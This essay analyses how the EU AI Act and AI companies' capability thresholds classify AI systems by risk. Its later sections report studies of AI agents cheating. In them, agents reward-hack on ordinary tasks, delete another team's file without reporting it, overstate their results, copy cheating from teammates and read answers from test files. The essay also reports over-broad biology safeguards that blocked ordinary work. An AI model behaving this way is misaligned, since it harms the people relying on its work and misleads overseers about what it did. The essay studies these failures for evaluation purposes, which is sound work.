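The product-safety route uses Annex I, a list of EU laws on products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances. A system qualifies if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. The drafters thus relied on older laws to determine which products are dangerous enough to need an outside check.

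A component counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. Its provider intends it to save energy, which is not a safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if a fault could cause carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. AI that only adapts the heating schedule to the household's habits does not count, because the worst outcome is a cold room or a higher bill. The Commission notes that the provider has much more control over the result of the first test than of the second, which depends on how the system behaves.

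The other route relies on Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The entry on employment includes analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

A system with a listed use can still escape the tier under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. It has to meet at least one of four conditions, which the Act's preamble illustrates:

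- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates among a large number of applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the wording of a document.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review. An example is software that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern.
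- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating files.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm's commentary, *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, adds some of the Commission's examples, such as sorting documents and supplying references to regulations. These tasks qualify as long as the system does not assess the particular case.

The profiling rule overrides all four conditions. A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, which in EU data protection law means using personal data automatically to evaluate somebody, for example to predict how well they will do a job. Three products show how the steps fit together:

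| Step | Email summariser | CV-ranking tool | Tool that finds duplicate applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated product or safety component? | No | No | No |
| Listed use? | No | Yes, recruitment | Yes, if finding duplicates counts as filtering applications |
| One of the four conditions? | Not relevant | The seller might claim it prepares for an assessment | Yes, a narrow procedural task |
| Profiling? | Not relevant | Yes | No |
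| Result | Not high-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |

The profiling rule matters most for the CV-ranking tool. Without it, the seller could argue that a ranking only prepares for the recruiter's decision, and an inspector would have to find out how much attention recruiters pay to the ranking. Under the rule, the inspector only has to establish that the tool evaluates applicants, which is much easier.

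A provider that relies on one of the four conditions has to document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, shortened the entry. Providers still name the condition but no longer summarise their grounds. This saves them little work, since they have to write the reasoning down anyway, and it makes unconvincing claims harder for outsiders to spot.

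### What the provider intends

Article 6 classifies a system by its "intended purpose" rather than by what customers do with it. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions the provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

This definition lets a provider know its system's class before it has any customers, but it also makes the class depend partly on what the provider writes. The European Commission tries to limit this in draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system as high-risk, especially where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible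 and foreseeable. Any limits must appear clearly in all the provider's materials, so excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or marketing promote it.

Suppose the maker of the email summariser starts to sell it as an assistant for all office paperwork. It can now read attachments, compare documents and answer questions about them, and the brochure shows a personnel manager at work. Under the draft guidelines the assistant is high-risk, even if nobody has used it to rank a job applicant yet. A rival could sell identical software and stay out of the high-risk tier by consistently stating in its documents that the product is not for recruitment.

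That difference is less arbitrary than it looks if the documents affect behaviour. Firms with legal departments read usage restrictions, and a seller that can't mention recruitment will probably attract fewer recruiters. But the draft only requires providers to describe the limits, not to build them into the software, so a recruiter who ignores the manual can still paste in fifty CVs.

The recruiter may then take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. It is unclear whether pasting CVs into a general chatbot is such a change, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. If it is, thousands of small employers could become providers without knowing it. Otherwise, applicants screened with a chatbot will remain less protected than those screened with a dedicated tool.

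The 2026 amendments require the original provider to give a new one documentation, an explanation of known failures and technical access, unless the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear statement is therefore enough to remove this duty, although under the Commission's draft a bare statement is not enough to put a system in a more lightly regulated class.

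The Commission's guidelines will matter in practice, even though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They were legally due by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. In early December, the May draft still seems to be the current one.

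### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A CV-ranking tool that launches in November 2027 and hardly changes can therefore stay outside the high-risk duties indefinitely, while a rival that launches in January 2028 has to meet them. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Safety laws often exempt existing products because rebuilding what people already use is expensive. This reason is weaker for software, which firms update constantly anyway.

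The European Union also added three paragraphs on safety components to Article 6. AI that firms use solely for convenience, performance or quality control, in matters unrelated to safety, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This is close to the Commission's reading in the draft, and the rules would still cover the gas appliance. Products that need an outside assessment only because of an issue such as radio interference no longer meet the second condition of the product-safety route.

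Legislators made a bigger change for machinery by moving the EU's machinery law to a different part of Annex I. AI safety components in machines can still be classified as high-risk, but most of the Act no longer applies to them directly, and the machinery law has to impose equivalent requirements instead. A manufacturer can therefore no longer determine its duties just from whether its system is high-risk.

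The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and calls the changes to it "more cosmetic than real". She is right about the listed uses, since the amending law did not change Annex III or the four conditions for exemption from it, but the changes are more than cosmetic for makers of machinery.

### Can firms classify their own systems?

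The provider classifies its own system, and the authorities can check the result. This works only if people in ordinary firms can apply Article 6.

In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, used a draft of the Act to classify 106 AI systems for company functions such as personnel, marketing and finance. Its reviewers put 18 per cent in the high-risk class and 42 per cent outside it, and could not decide about the other 40 per cent. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent, whereas the Commission had expected 5 to 15. These figures are out of date, because legislators had not yet settled the four exceptions and the profiling rule, and the systems were not a random sample. Still, 40 per cent is a high undecided share for reviewers who had studied the text.

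Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the rules in the Act's final text into a web tool that asks a series of questions, offers definitions and examples, and ends with a class. All 78 participants worked at one global company with more than 100,000 employees, and each classified an AI system from their own work. Researchers watched 11 of them, and the other 67 worked alone while the tool recorded their clicks.

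Twenty-one of the 67 said that particular questions had given them difficulty. Nine of them named the question of whether another EU product law covers the system and requires an outside assessment. Answering it requires knowing the scope and procedures of about twenty laws. Participants in the observed group also had trouble with "safety component", which the AI Act and the machinery law define differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition may apply it by mistake. Some participants got the section on banned practices wrong because they considered possible misuse of their system instead of its purpose.

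After the observed sessions, half of respondents said they felt confident using the tool on their own. Participants in the second group rated access to an expert as the most helpful kind of support, yet only 6 of the 67 clicked to get an expert's contact details. The group used definitions and examples most often and hardly used the legal text.

This study measured difficulty and confidence, not accuracy. The researchers saw some participants choose wrong classes in the first phase but published no rate of correct answers, and a confident participant may have been wrong. Only one person classified each system, so the study can't show whether assessors would agree. Schnitzer and colleagues mention an earlier study by Hanif and others that did focus on accuracy and found early signs that people without legal training could classify systems, but it used a draft of the Act. Many of Schnitzer's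 participants worked on factory automation, rail vehicles or buildings, where product law comes up constantly. A firm that makes hiring software, by contrast, would rarely need the product-safety route and would probably struggle more with the four exceptions.

Nobody seems to have run trials like the DSM-5 field trials for Article 6, and the 2026 postponement gives the Commission a year in which it could. If the kappa for "materially influences a decision" is as low as the one for major depression, it would be better to know before the duties start.

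### Is the list based on risk?

The most common objection to Annex III is that politicians negotiated it, so the "risk" in "high-risk" is only a label. This is partly true. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that the Commission has not published a method for calculating risk, either in its 2021 impact assessment or in its recent guidelines. To add a use to the list, the Commission has to show that it poses at least as much risk as the uses already there, so a poorly chosen entry would lower the standard for later ones.

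The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Gasiola and colleagues show how much room for interpretation each of these terms leaves.

The probability of harm depends on what counts as an event. If a CV-ranking tool has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly excluding somebody each time it processes an application, the chance that it wrongly excludes at least one person over 1,000 applications is 63 per cent. Sparse data can also hide harm. A provider that checks 500 rankings and finds no unfair exclusion might report a probability of zero, but that result is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or 120 people among 20,000 applicants. A provider that counts only observed harms therefore has a reason to check less often.

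Harm to a right has no natural unit of severity. The Commission conceded in its impact assessment that nobody could express the effect on fundamental rights in money. A price for the loss of free speech or a fair trial would mean little, although courts sometimes award money for harms to rights. One EU court ordered the Commission to pay 400 euros to a man whose data it had transferred unlawfully. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms by severity instead, as courts do when they decide which of two rights should prevail in a case.

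"Combination" is the hardest of the three. The textbook method multiplies each possible harm's probability by its severity and adds up the results. Suppose a tool for assessing asylum claims makes one catastrophic mistake in 10,000 cases, and an email summariser leaves out something mildly useful in one email out of five. If a catastrophe scores 1,000 and an omission scores 1, the asylum tool gets 0.1 and the summariser 0.2. The method therefore ranks the summariser as more dangerous, a result few people would accept.

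Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act follows a severity-first approach, in which the regulator first assesses how severe the harm could be and estimates its probability only for systems above some severity threshold. This approach excludes the summariser at the first step. As evidence, the paper cites the ban on police use of real-time facial recognition in public places, which applies regardless of the probability of harm. It reads the Article 6(3) exceptions as a later check on probability for uses already listed because of their severity. The order matters because a regulator who began with probability would exclude the asylum tool, whose mistakes are rare.

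The Act is more coherent than its critics allow if its list of uses reflects how severe the harm could be and its four exceptions reflect how probable the harm is. But part of the evidence for this reading is circular, because the main sign that legislators judged a use's potential harm severe is that they listed it. The exceptions also don't mention probability. They describe tasks, such as indexing files, that are treated as a sign of low probability of harm, and nobody has tested how reliable that sign is.

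Gasiola and colleagues treat the severity and probability of harm as part of a wider assessment. Regulators weigh the possible harm against the system's purpose, and the risk a duty would remove against its cost to firms and authorities. The ban on emotion recognition at work fits this description. Legislators allow it for medical or safety reasons because those purposes are better, even though the intrusion is no smaller. On this account, the list of uses is political but not therefore arbitrary, since somebody has to decide how much a tired driver's privacy matters compared with preventing a crash.

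The reply holds for how legislators weigh the facts, but not for the facts themselves. Whether CV-ranking tools wrongly exclude more people than human recruiters do, and whether some unlisted tool is worse, are questions for research. For example, software that ranks prospective tenants is not on the list unless it evaluates their creditworthiness. Annual reviews of the list could gradually bring in such evidence. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas, and can remove one if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Only new legislation can add a ninth area.

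### One system, several classes

Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that the Commission's pyramid misdescribes the Act by suggesting that each system belongs on exactly one level.

The pyramid's "limited risk" level is really a set of duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI, which apply alongside the duties of the other levels. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is high-risk and also has to disclose that it is a chatbot. The pyramid also omits systems that have a listed use but are exempt from the high-risk level under Article 6(3). These carry documentation and registration duties that ordinary unregulated systems don't. Gasiola treats them as a separate level, which he calls non-high risk. The tool that finds duplicate applications belongs there, and the email summariser belongs at the bottom level.

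He replaces the pyramid with a decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions that leads every system to one set of rules. This resolves most of the complaint that the Act's categories overlap, because overlapping duties do no harm if firms can tell which ones apply. For example, a building can be subject to both fire and noise rules without anybody thinking the classification has failed.

Overlap between classes is a problem when their rules conflict, as when one class bans a use and another permits it under conditions. Schnitzer and colleagues cite a study of facial processing, done while the Act was still a draft, in which some uses could not be assigned unambiguously to one class. A decision diagram doesn't help there, because its questions still contain vague terms such as "significant risk".

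### Systems without a single use

Use-based classes were easiest to apply when each AI product did one thing. A general assistant can draft a birthday speech and rank applicants, and neither task is usefully described as its intended purpose. Legislators addressed part of this problem by adding separate rules for general-purpose models, but someone still has to classify the finished assistant under Article 6.

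In the draft, the Commission treats broad presentation as covering the high-risk uses. Applied strictly, this would put many popular assistants in the high-risk tier and subject their providers to duties designed for specialised tools. It is hard to see how a provider could test an assistant for bias in hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and asylum decisions at once, since each involves different affected groups and measures of error. Most providers would presumably prefer to exclude the listed uses in all their materials. The law would then change what providers promise, but their assistants would still be able to rank CVs.

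In July 2026 the European Union introduced a ban that depends on what an AI system can do as well as on its intended use. The ban, which has applied since 2 December, covers systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell a system intended for this purpose. They also may not sell one that lacks adequate safeguards if it can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material without significant technical modification. A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if its documentation forbids such images.

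With this wording, a provider can get out of the class by adding safeguards that work, but not by changing its description. Inspectors have a harder job, because they have to judge whether the safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", and two authorities may well disagree about that. The same approach would be harder to use for recruitment. Hardly anybody has a legitimate reason to ask for a fake intimate picture of a neighbour, so a provider can block the request outright. But teachers, editors and applicants compare two people's written work every day, and an assistant that refused to do so would be much less useful to them.

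## What does classifying AI by its capabilities get right and wrong?

A provider can keep a general assistant out of the EU's high-risk tier by wording its manual carefully, but the assistant can still do everything the manual excludes. A capability-based tier avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do, whatever its maker says it is for.

### Harm without a declared use

A person with little training who wants to make a dangerous pathogen could use the same general-purpose model that summarises other customers' email. Its advertised uses are all harmless, so a regulator who sorted products by use would have no reason to examine it before release. The danger depends on whether the model can get a novice past the hard steps and whether the novice can access it. Many governments similarly require a licence to buy dynamite, whatever the buyer plans to do with it.

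Declared uses can mislead even when the user has a respectable job. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). A scheme based on use would probably have counted "scientific research" in their favour.

Capability tiers also put duties on the developer, which can act before a model causes harm. It can test the model before release, filter dangerous requests or hold the model back. Once it has published the parameters for anyone to download, it can do little except warn people, so a class that took effect only after the first known misuse would come too late for that model.

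### How a company assigns a tier

Several AI companies have written capability tiers into their safety policies. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level for models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, and a Critical level for those that could help experts develop new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and the company's 2026 documents show how it applies a written threshold to reach a decision.

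Anthropic gives both definitions in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards from September 2026:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | people with a basic technical background, such as a first degree in science | significantly help them to make or obtain, and use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
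| CB-2 | a well-resourced team | stand in for the scarce world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon |

Both definitions describe what people could achieve with the model. Anthropic can't let anyone build the weapon to find out, so its testers use substitutes. Automated tests for CB-1 include virology questions with images and long tasks in which the model plans how to acquire a pathogen. In one CB-2 test, the model designs RNA sequences, and Anthropic compares the results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

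Experts also work with the model on a catastrophic scenario and then rate its help on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, and a 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Some of this wide spread may come from differences between the scenarios, because each chemistry expert developed their own.

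Another exercise tested more directly whether a model can replace specialists. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise agree that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise.

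This result seems to support the view that the model can substitute for scarce experts. But five teams are very few, the task was defensive, and a plant pathologist with a doctorate isn't one of a handful of world-leading specialists. Anthropic gave more weight to the weaknesses reported by its expert testers, who found that the model rarely had new ideas, misjudged which options were promising, and made errors that only someone with expertise would catch. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2.

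The company reached the same conclusion about four models in about five months:

| Model | Date (2026) | Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | not crossed, but "much less clear" than for earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | not crossed; modest gains over Mythos 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | not crossed; only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 |
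| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | not crossed |

For the lower threshold, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 uses a more cautious rule and treats the model "as having CB-1 capabilities". In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and that it has treated earlier models as passing as a precaution. In practice, the CB-1 class therefore contains the models that Anthropic can't show to be below the threshold. The class is over-inclusive by design, which is reasonable where failing to identify a capable model could lead to a catastrophe.

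### Who would notice if the line moved?

The November decision depended heavily on judgement. According to the system card, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed CB-2, but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. He calls the process "a function of vibes" and says it usually leads to good decisions, but doubts that it would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

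Anthropic can answer the demand for a numerical threshold by pointing out that saving a team 15 days is not the same as replacing a specialist it could not otherwise hire, and that no report in the exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A score of 4 on the expert scale would also be a natural threshold, since it describes a world-leading expert and, as of September, no expert had given any model that score. But Anthropic has not committed to treating a 4, or any number of 4s, as crossing the threshold.

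Numerical thresholds also require judgement. Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up research, and one of the company's measures is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress over a sustained period. Anthropic found no such doubling and decided that the threshold had not been crossed. Mowshowitz objects to that decision. According to him, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Careful assessors can disagree here because the estimate's margin of error is much larger than its distance from two.

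The wording of a threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer text requires that the model be able to functionally replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks narrower, since a model could greatly help an expert-backed team without being able to replace those specialists. The change may have affected how Mythos 5 was classified. In the June system card, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

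Outside checks are limited. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* concludes that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on exercises with human experts, which outsiders can't easily repeat. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on AI research, not biology, using five tasks over ten business days, and stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR wrote the first draft of its summary and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit it.

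Anthropic therefore writes the definition, runs most of the tests and decides which tier applies. This is easier to accept in a voluntary policy than in law, but the two are converging. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework uses corresponding tiers to meet its obligations under a California law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

### Do the duties fit?

Capability tiers match duties to risks well. Anthropic's safeguards for CB-1 models include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. Each blocks a way for someone who might misuse the model's knowledge to get it, and the same measures would work for almost any dangerous knowledge.

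The safeguards also block people with good reasons to ask. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. A cut of that size suggests the first version had stopped a lot of ordinary biology. Anthropic could tell from the tier that it needed a filter, but not how strict the filter should be.

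A capability tier applies to a model, but risk also depends on the safeguards in the system around it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The two products therefore share a tier but carry different risks. A law that set duties by the model's tier would treat them the same unless it also counted safeguards.

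Even at Anthropic, the two CB tiers no longer determine which safeguards a model gets. Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, but the company still restricted access to its research biology abilities because it considered them advanced enough to warrant it. The restriction may be a sensible response to doubt, and it reduces the damage if the CB-2 decision was wrong, but it also makes the label less important. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the version of the policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Psychiatrists made a similar change when they added severity ratings to their diagnoses, and it had a similar drawback. An outsider can check whether a company applied the duties of a tier much more easily than whether it weighed everything properly.

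### The EU's class for the most capable models

The EU AI Act has a capability tier for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51(1), a model belongs to this tier if suitable technical tools, such as benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities". It also belongs if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though training computation is an imperfect proxy for capability.

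Elsewhere, the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is relative, whereas CB-1 describes a fixed ability. A model that led the field in 2024 falls well short of today's leaders, so on a literal reading it no longer has high-impact capabilities, although it is as dangerous as it was. The Act's presumption about computation may still keep it in the class. A relative definition also always covers some models, even if the best ones are harmless.

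Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that regulators don't know in advance which abilities will turn out to be dangerous. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the most advanced models as likely to have capabilities that nobody can readily predict before development, or even know immediately afterwards. CB-1 and CB-2 cover only a danger that was foreseen. A class for the most advanced models, whatever they can do, also includes those with unexpected capabilities.

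When the Commission decides for itself, it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations of capability
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high from 10,000 registered business users
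- the number of registered end users

Most of the criteria in Annex XIII are not capabilities. Parameters, data and computation are inputs to training, and the numbers of users measure reach. A mediocre model with many users might qualify because of its "impact", whereas a very capable model with few users would have to qualify on ability. Annex XIII also has no rule for combining the criteria, which leaves the Commission free to deal with unusual cases but means developers can't predict its decisions.

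Classification now has serious consequences. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or 15 million euros. The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders should be able to compare its decisions with the criteria.

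### Do capabilities come in bundles?

A class for the "most capable" models makes most sense if capabilities rise together, because a regulator could then tell roughly how good a model was at virology from its general capability. On Boyd's account, capability would then be a cluster of properties, with training as the mechanism that holds it together.

Researchers have looked for such clusters with factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many scores by a few underlying quantities. David Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in performance. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that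 three factors fitted the data better than one. They interpreted the three as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

Prediction is a harder test, because a factor could summarise old scores well and still be useless for new tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes about 100 public models by their positions on a few dimensions, three of which capture about 97 per cent of the variance in standard benchmark scores. These positions predicted how well models would do on tasks outside the standard set, including GPT-4's performance as an agent. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates the questions in 63 tasks on 18 scales by what they demand, such as knowledge or reasoning, and estimates the abilities of 15 models on the same scales. The resulting profiles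 predicted success on individual questions better than the standard methods did, especially for new tasks.

These studies are good evidence that model capabilities are projectible in general. They are weaker evidence for the narrow group of models that regulators care about most, partly because the samples span such a wide range of models. If we tested children aged 4 to 14 on arithmetic and sprinting, the scores would correlate strongly, because both improve with age. Among ten-year-olds, most of the correlation would disappear. Similarly, a sample that runs from tiny models to the best available will produce a strong general factor, but that factor may explain little of the difference between this year's leading models.

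The leading models have uneven capabilities. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* describes that model as comparable to Claude Fable 5 on many evaluations but weaker in offensive cybersecurity and biology, partly because its training avoided relevant material. If a developer can raise a model's general ability while limiting a dangerous capability, the two are only loosely connected. A narrow model can also be dangerous without being good at much else. For this reason, the 2023 US executive order on AI, which the Institute for Law & AI's paper discusses, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models in general but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

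An AI system's capabilities can also be uneven within a single domain. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it very reliable for reviewing the literature but weak at coming up with new ideas. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, describes a similar gap in AI agents, which were much weaker on tasks where they could not improve step by step against a measurable score. On those tasks, they made critical errors and overstated what they had achieved.

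A tier defined by one domain is probably a better guide to that domain than a model's general rank. General rank is still useful for deciding which models to test. Few people would expect a model that fails ordinary chemistry exams to replace a world-leading weapons specialist, so a regulator with limited staff can reasonably start with the highest-ranked models and add narrow biological models separately.

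### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do when someone tries to make it, while a tendency is what the model does in ordinary use. A locksmith, for example, can open any door on the street but almost never does. For AI agents, which act with little supervision, tendencies matter at least as much as capabilities.

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios of ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was assigned to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

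| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable parameters | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A general capability ranking would not have predicted these rates, and might have misled a regulator. Opus 5.5 improves on Opus 5 in coding and agent tasks, and it cheated less than a third as often. Some of the strongest models on the market are at the top of the table. A regulator who used capability as a stand-in for conduct would have put the heaviest duties on agents that rarely cheat.

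The margins of error are wide. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences between models mean little, but no plausible margin of error could account for the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Classifying AI systems by tendency would also be difficult, because tendencies depend on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw a teammate's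 cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, and 34 per cent still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

The cheating rate therefore depends on both the model and how it is set up, and a deployer can change it by connecting agents to each other. A regulator who put a model in a "low cheating" tier based on single-agent tests could be badly wrong about the same model in a team. Capability seems to vary less between settings, though tools and memory can change it too.

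There is a good case for capability tiers when the risk is deliberate misuse, because a person who wants a weapon will keep trying even if the model usually refuses. Gray Swan measures how often attackers get past safeguards against biological misuse, and for GPT-6.2 Astra the rate is 2.9 per cent per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success in 24 tries. Attempts are not independent, and a provider may notice and close the account. But the model's usual behaviour still offers limited protection against such a user, and its capabilities determine how much harm a success could do.

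For accidents and for agents that misbehave on their own, capability sets only an upper limit on the damage. Anthropic seems to accept this, since its first threat model for autonomy considers deployment as well as ability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and hide it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes most of a long chapter to the separate question of whether such a system would do harm.

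### How far can anyone trust the tests?

Capability tests become less useful as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its concrete tests, so deciding its tier involved judgement calls. Once every leading model scores near the maximum, a test can't distinguish a model that helps novices from one that could replace an expert. It can still show that a weaker model falls short, so it may remain good enough for a low threshold.

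Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. Anthropic therefore ran some biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the training that makes it refuse, and noticed that even this version sometimes refused or underperformed. In the November exercise, teams reported problems with the tools and interfaces around the model, which the model itself did not necessarily cause. A poor result shows only what particular testers achieved with particular tools in a limited time, and a determined group with six months might achieve more. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one. Errors from too little effort all push a model towards the lighter tier.

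Cheating can make models look more capable than they are. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without an instruction not to cheat, the models passed an average of 41.5 per cent of tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent legitimately. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. Explicit warnings reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent of attempts overall, but increased it in four models.

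With a threshold at 35 per cent, the average model would be above the line by its raw score and below it with cheating excluded. The lower score may not always be the right one. A model that works out where the test keeps its answers has shown a little skill in attacking computers, unlike one that copies a solution from the internet, so the auditor has to decide which kinds of cheating count as evidence of the capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to review the full record of a model's reasoning and actions during its tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the resulting figures as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases of cheating.

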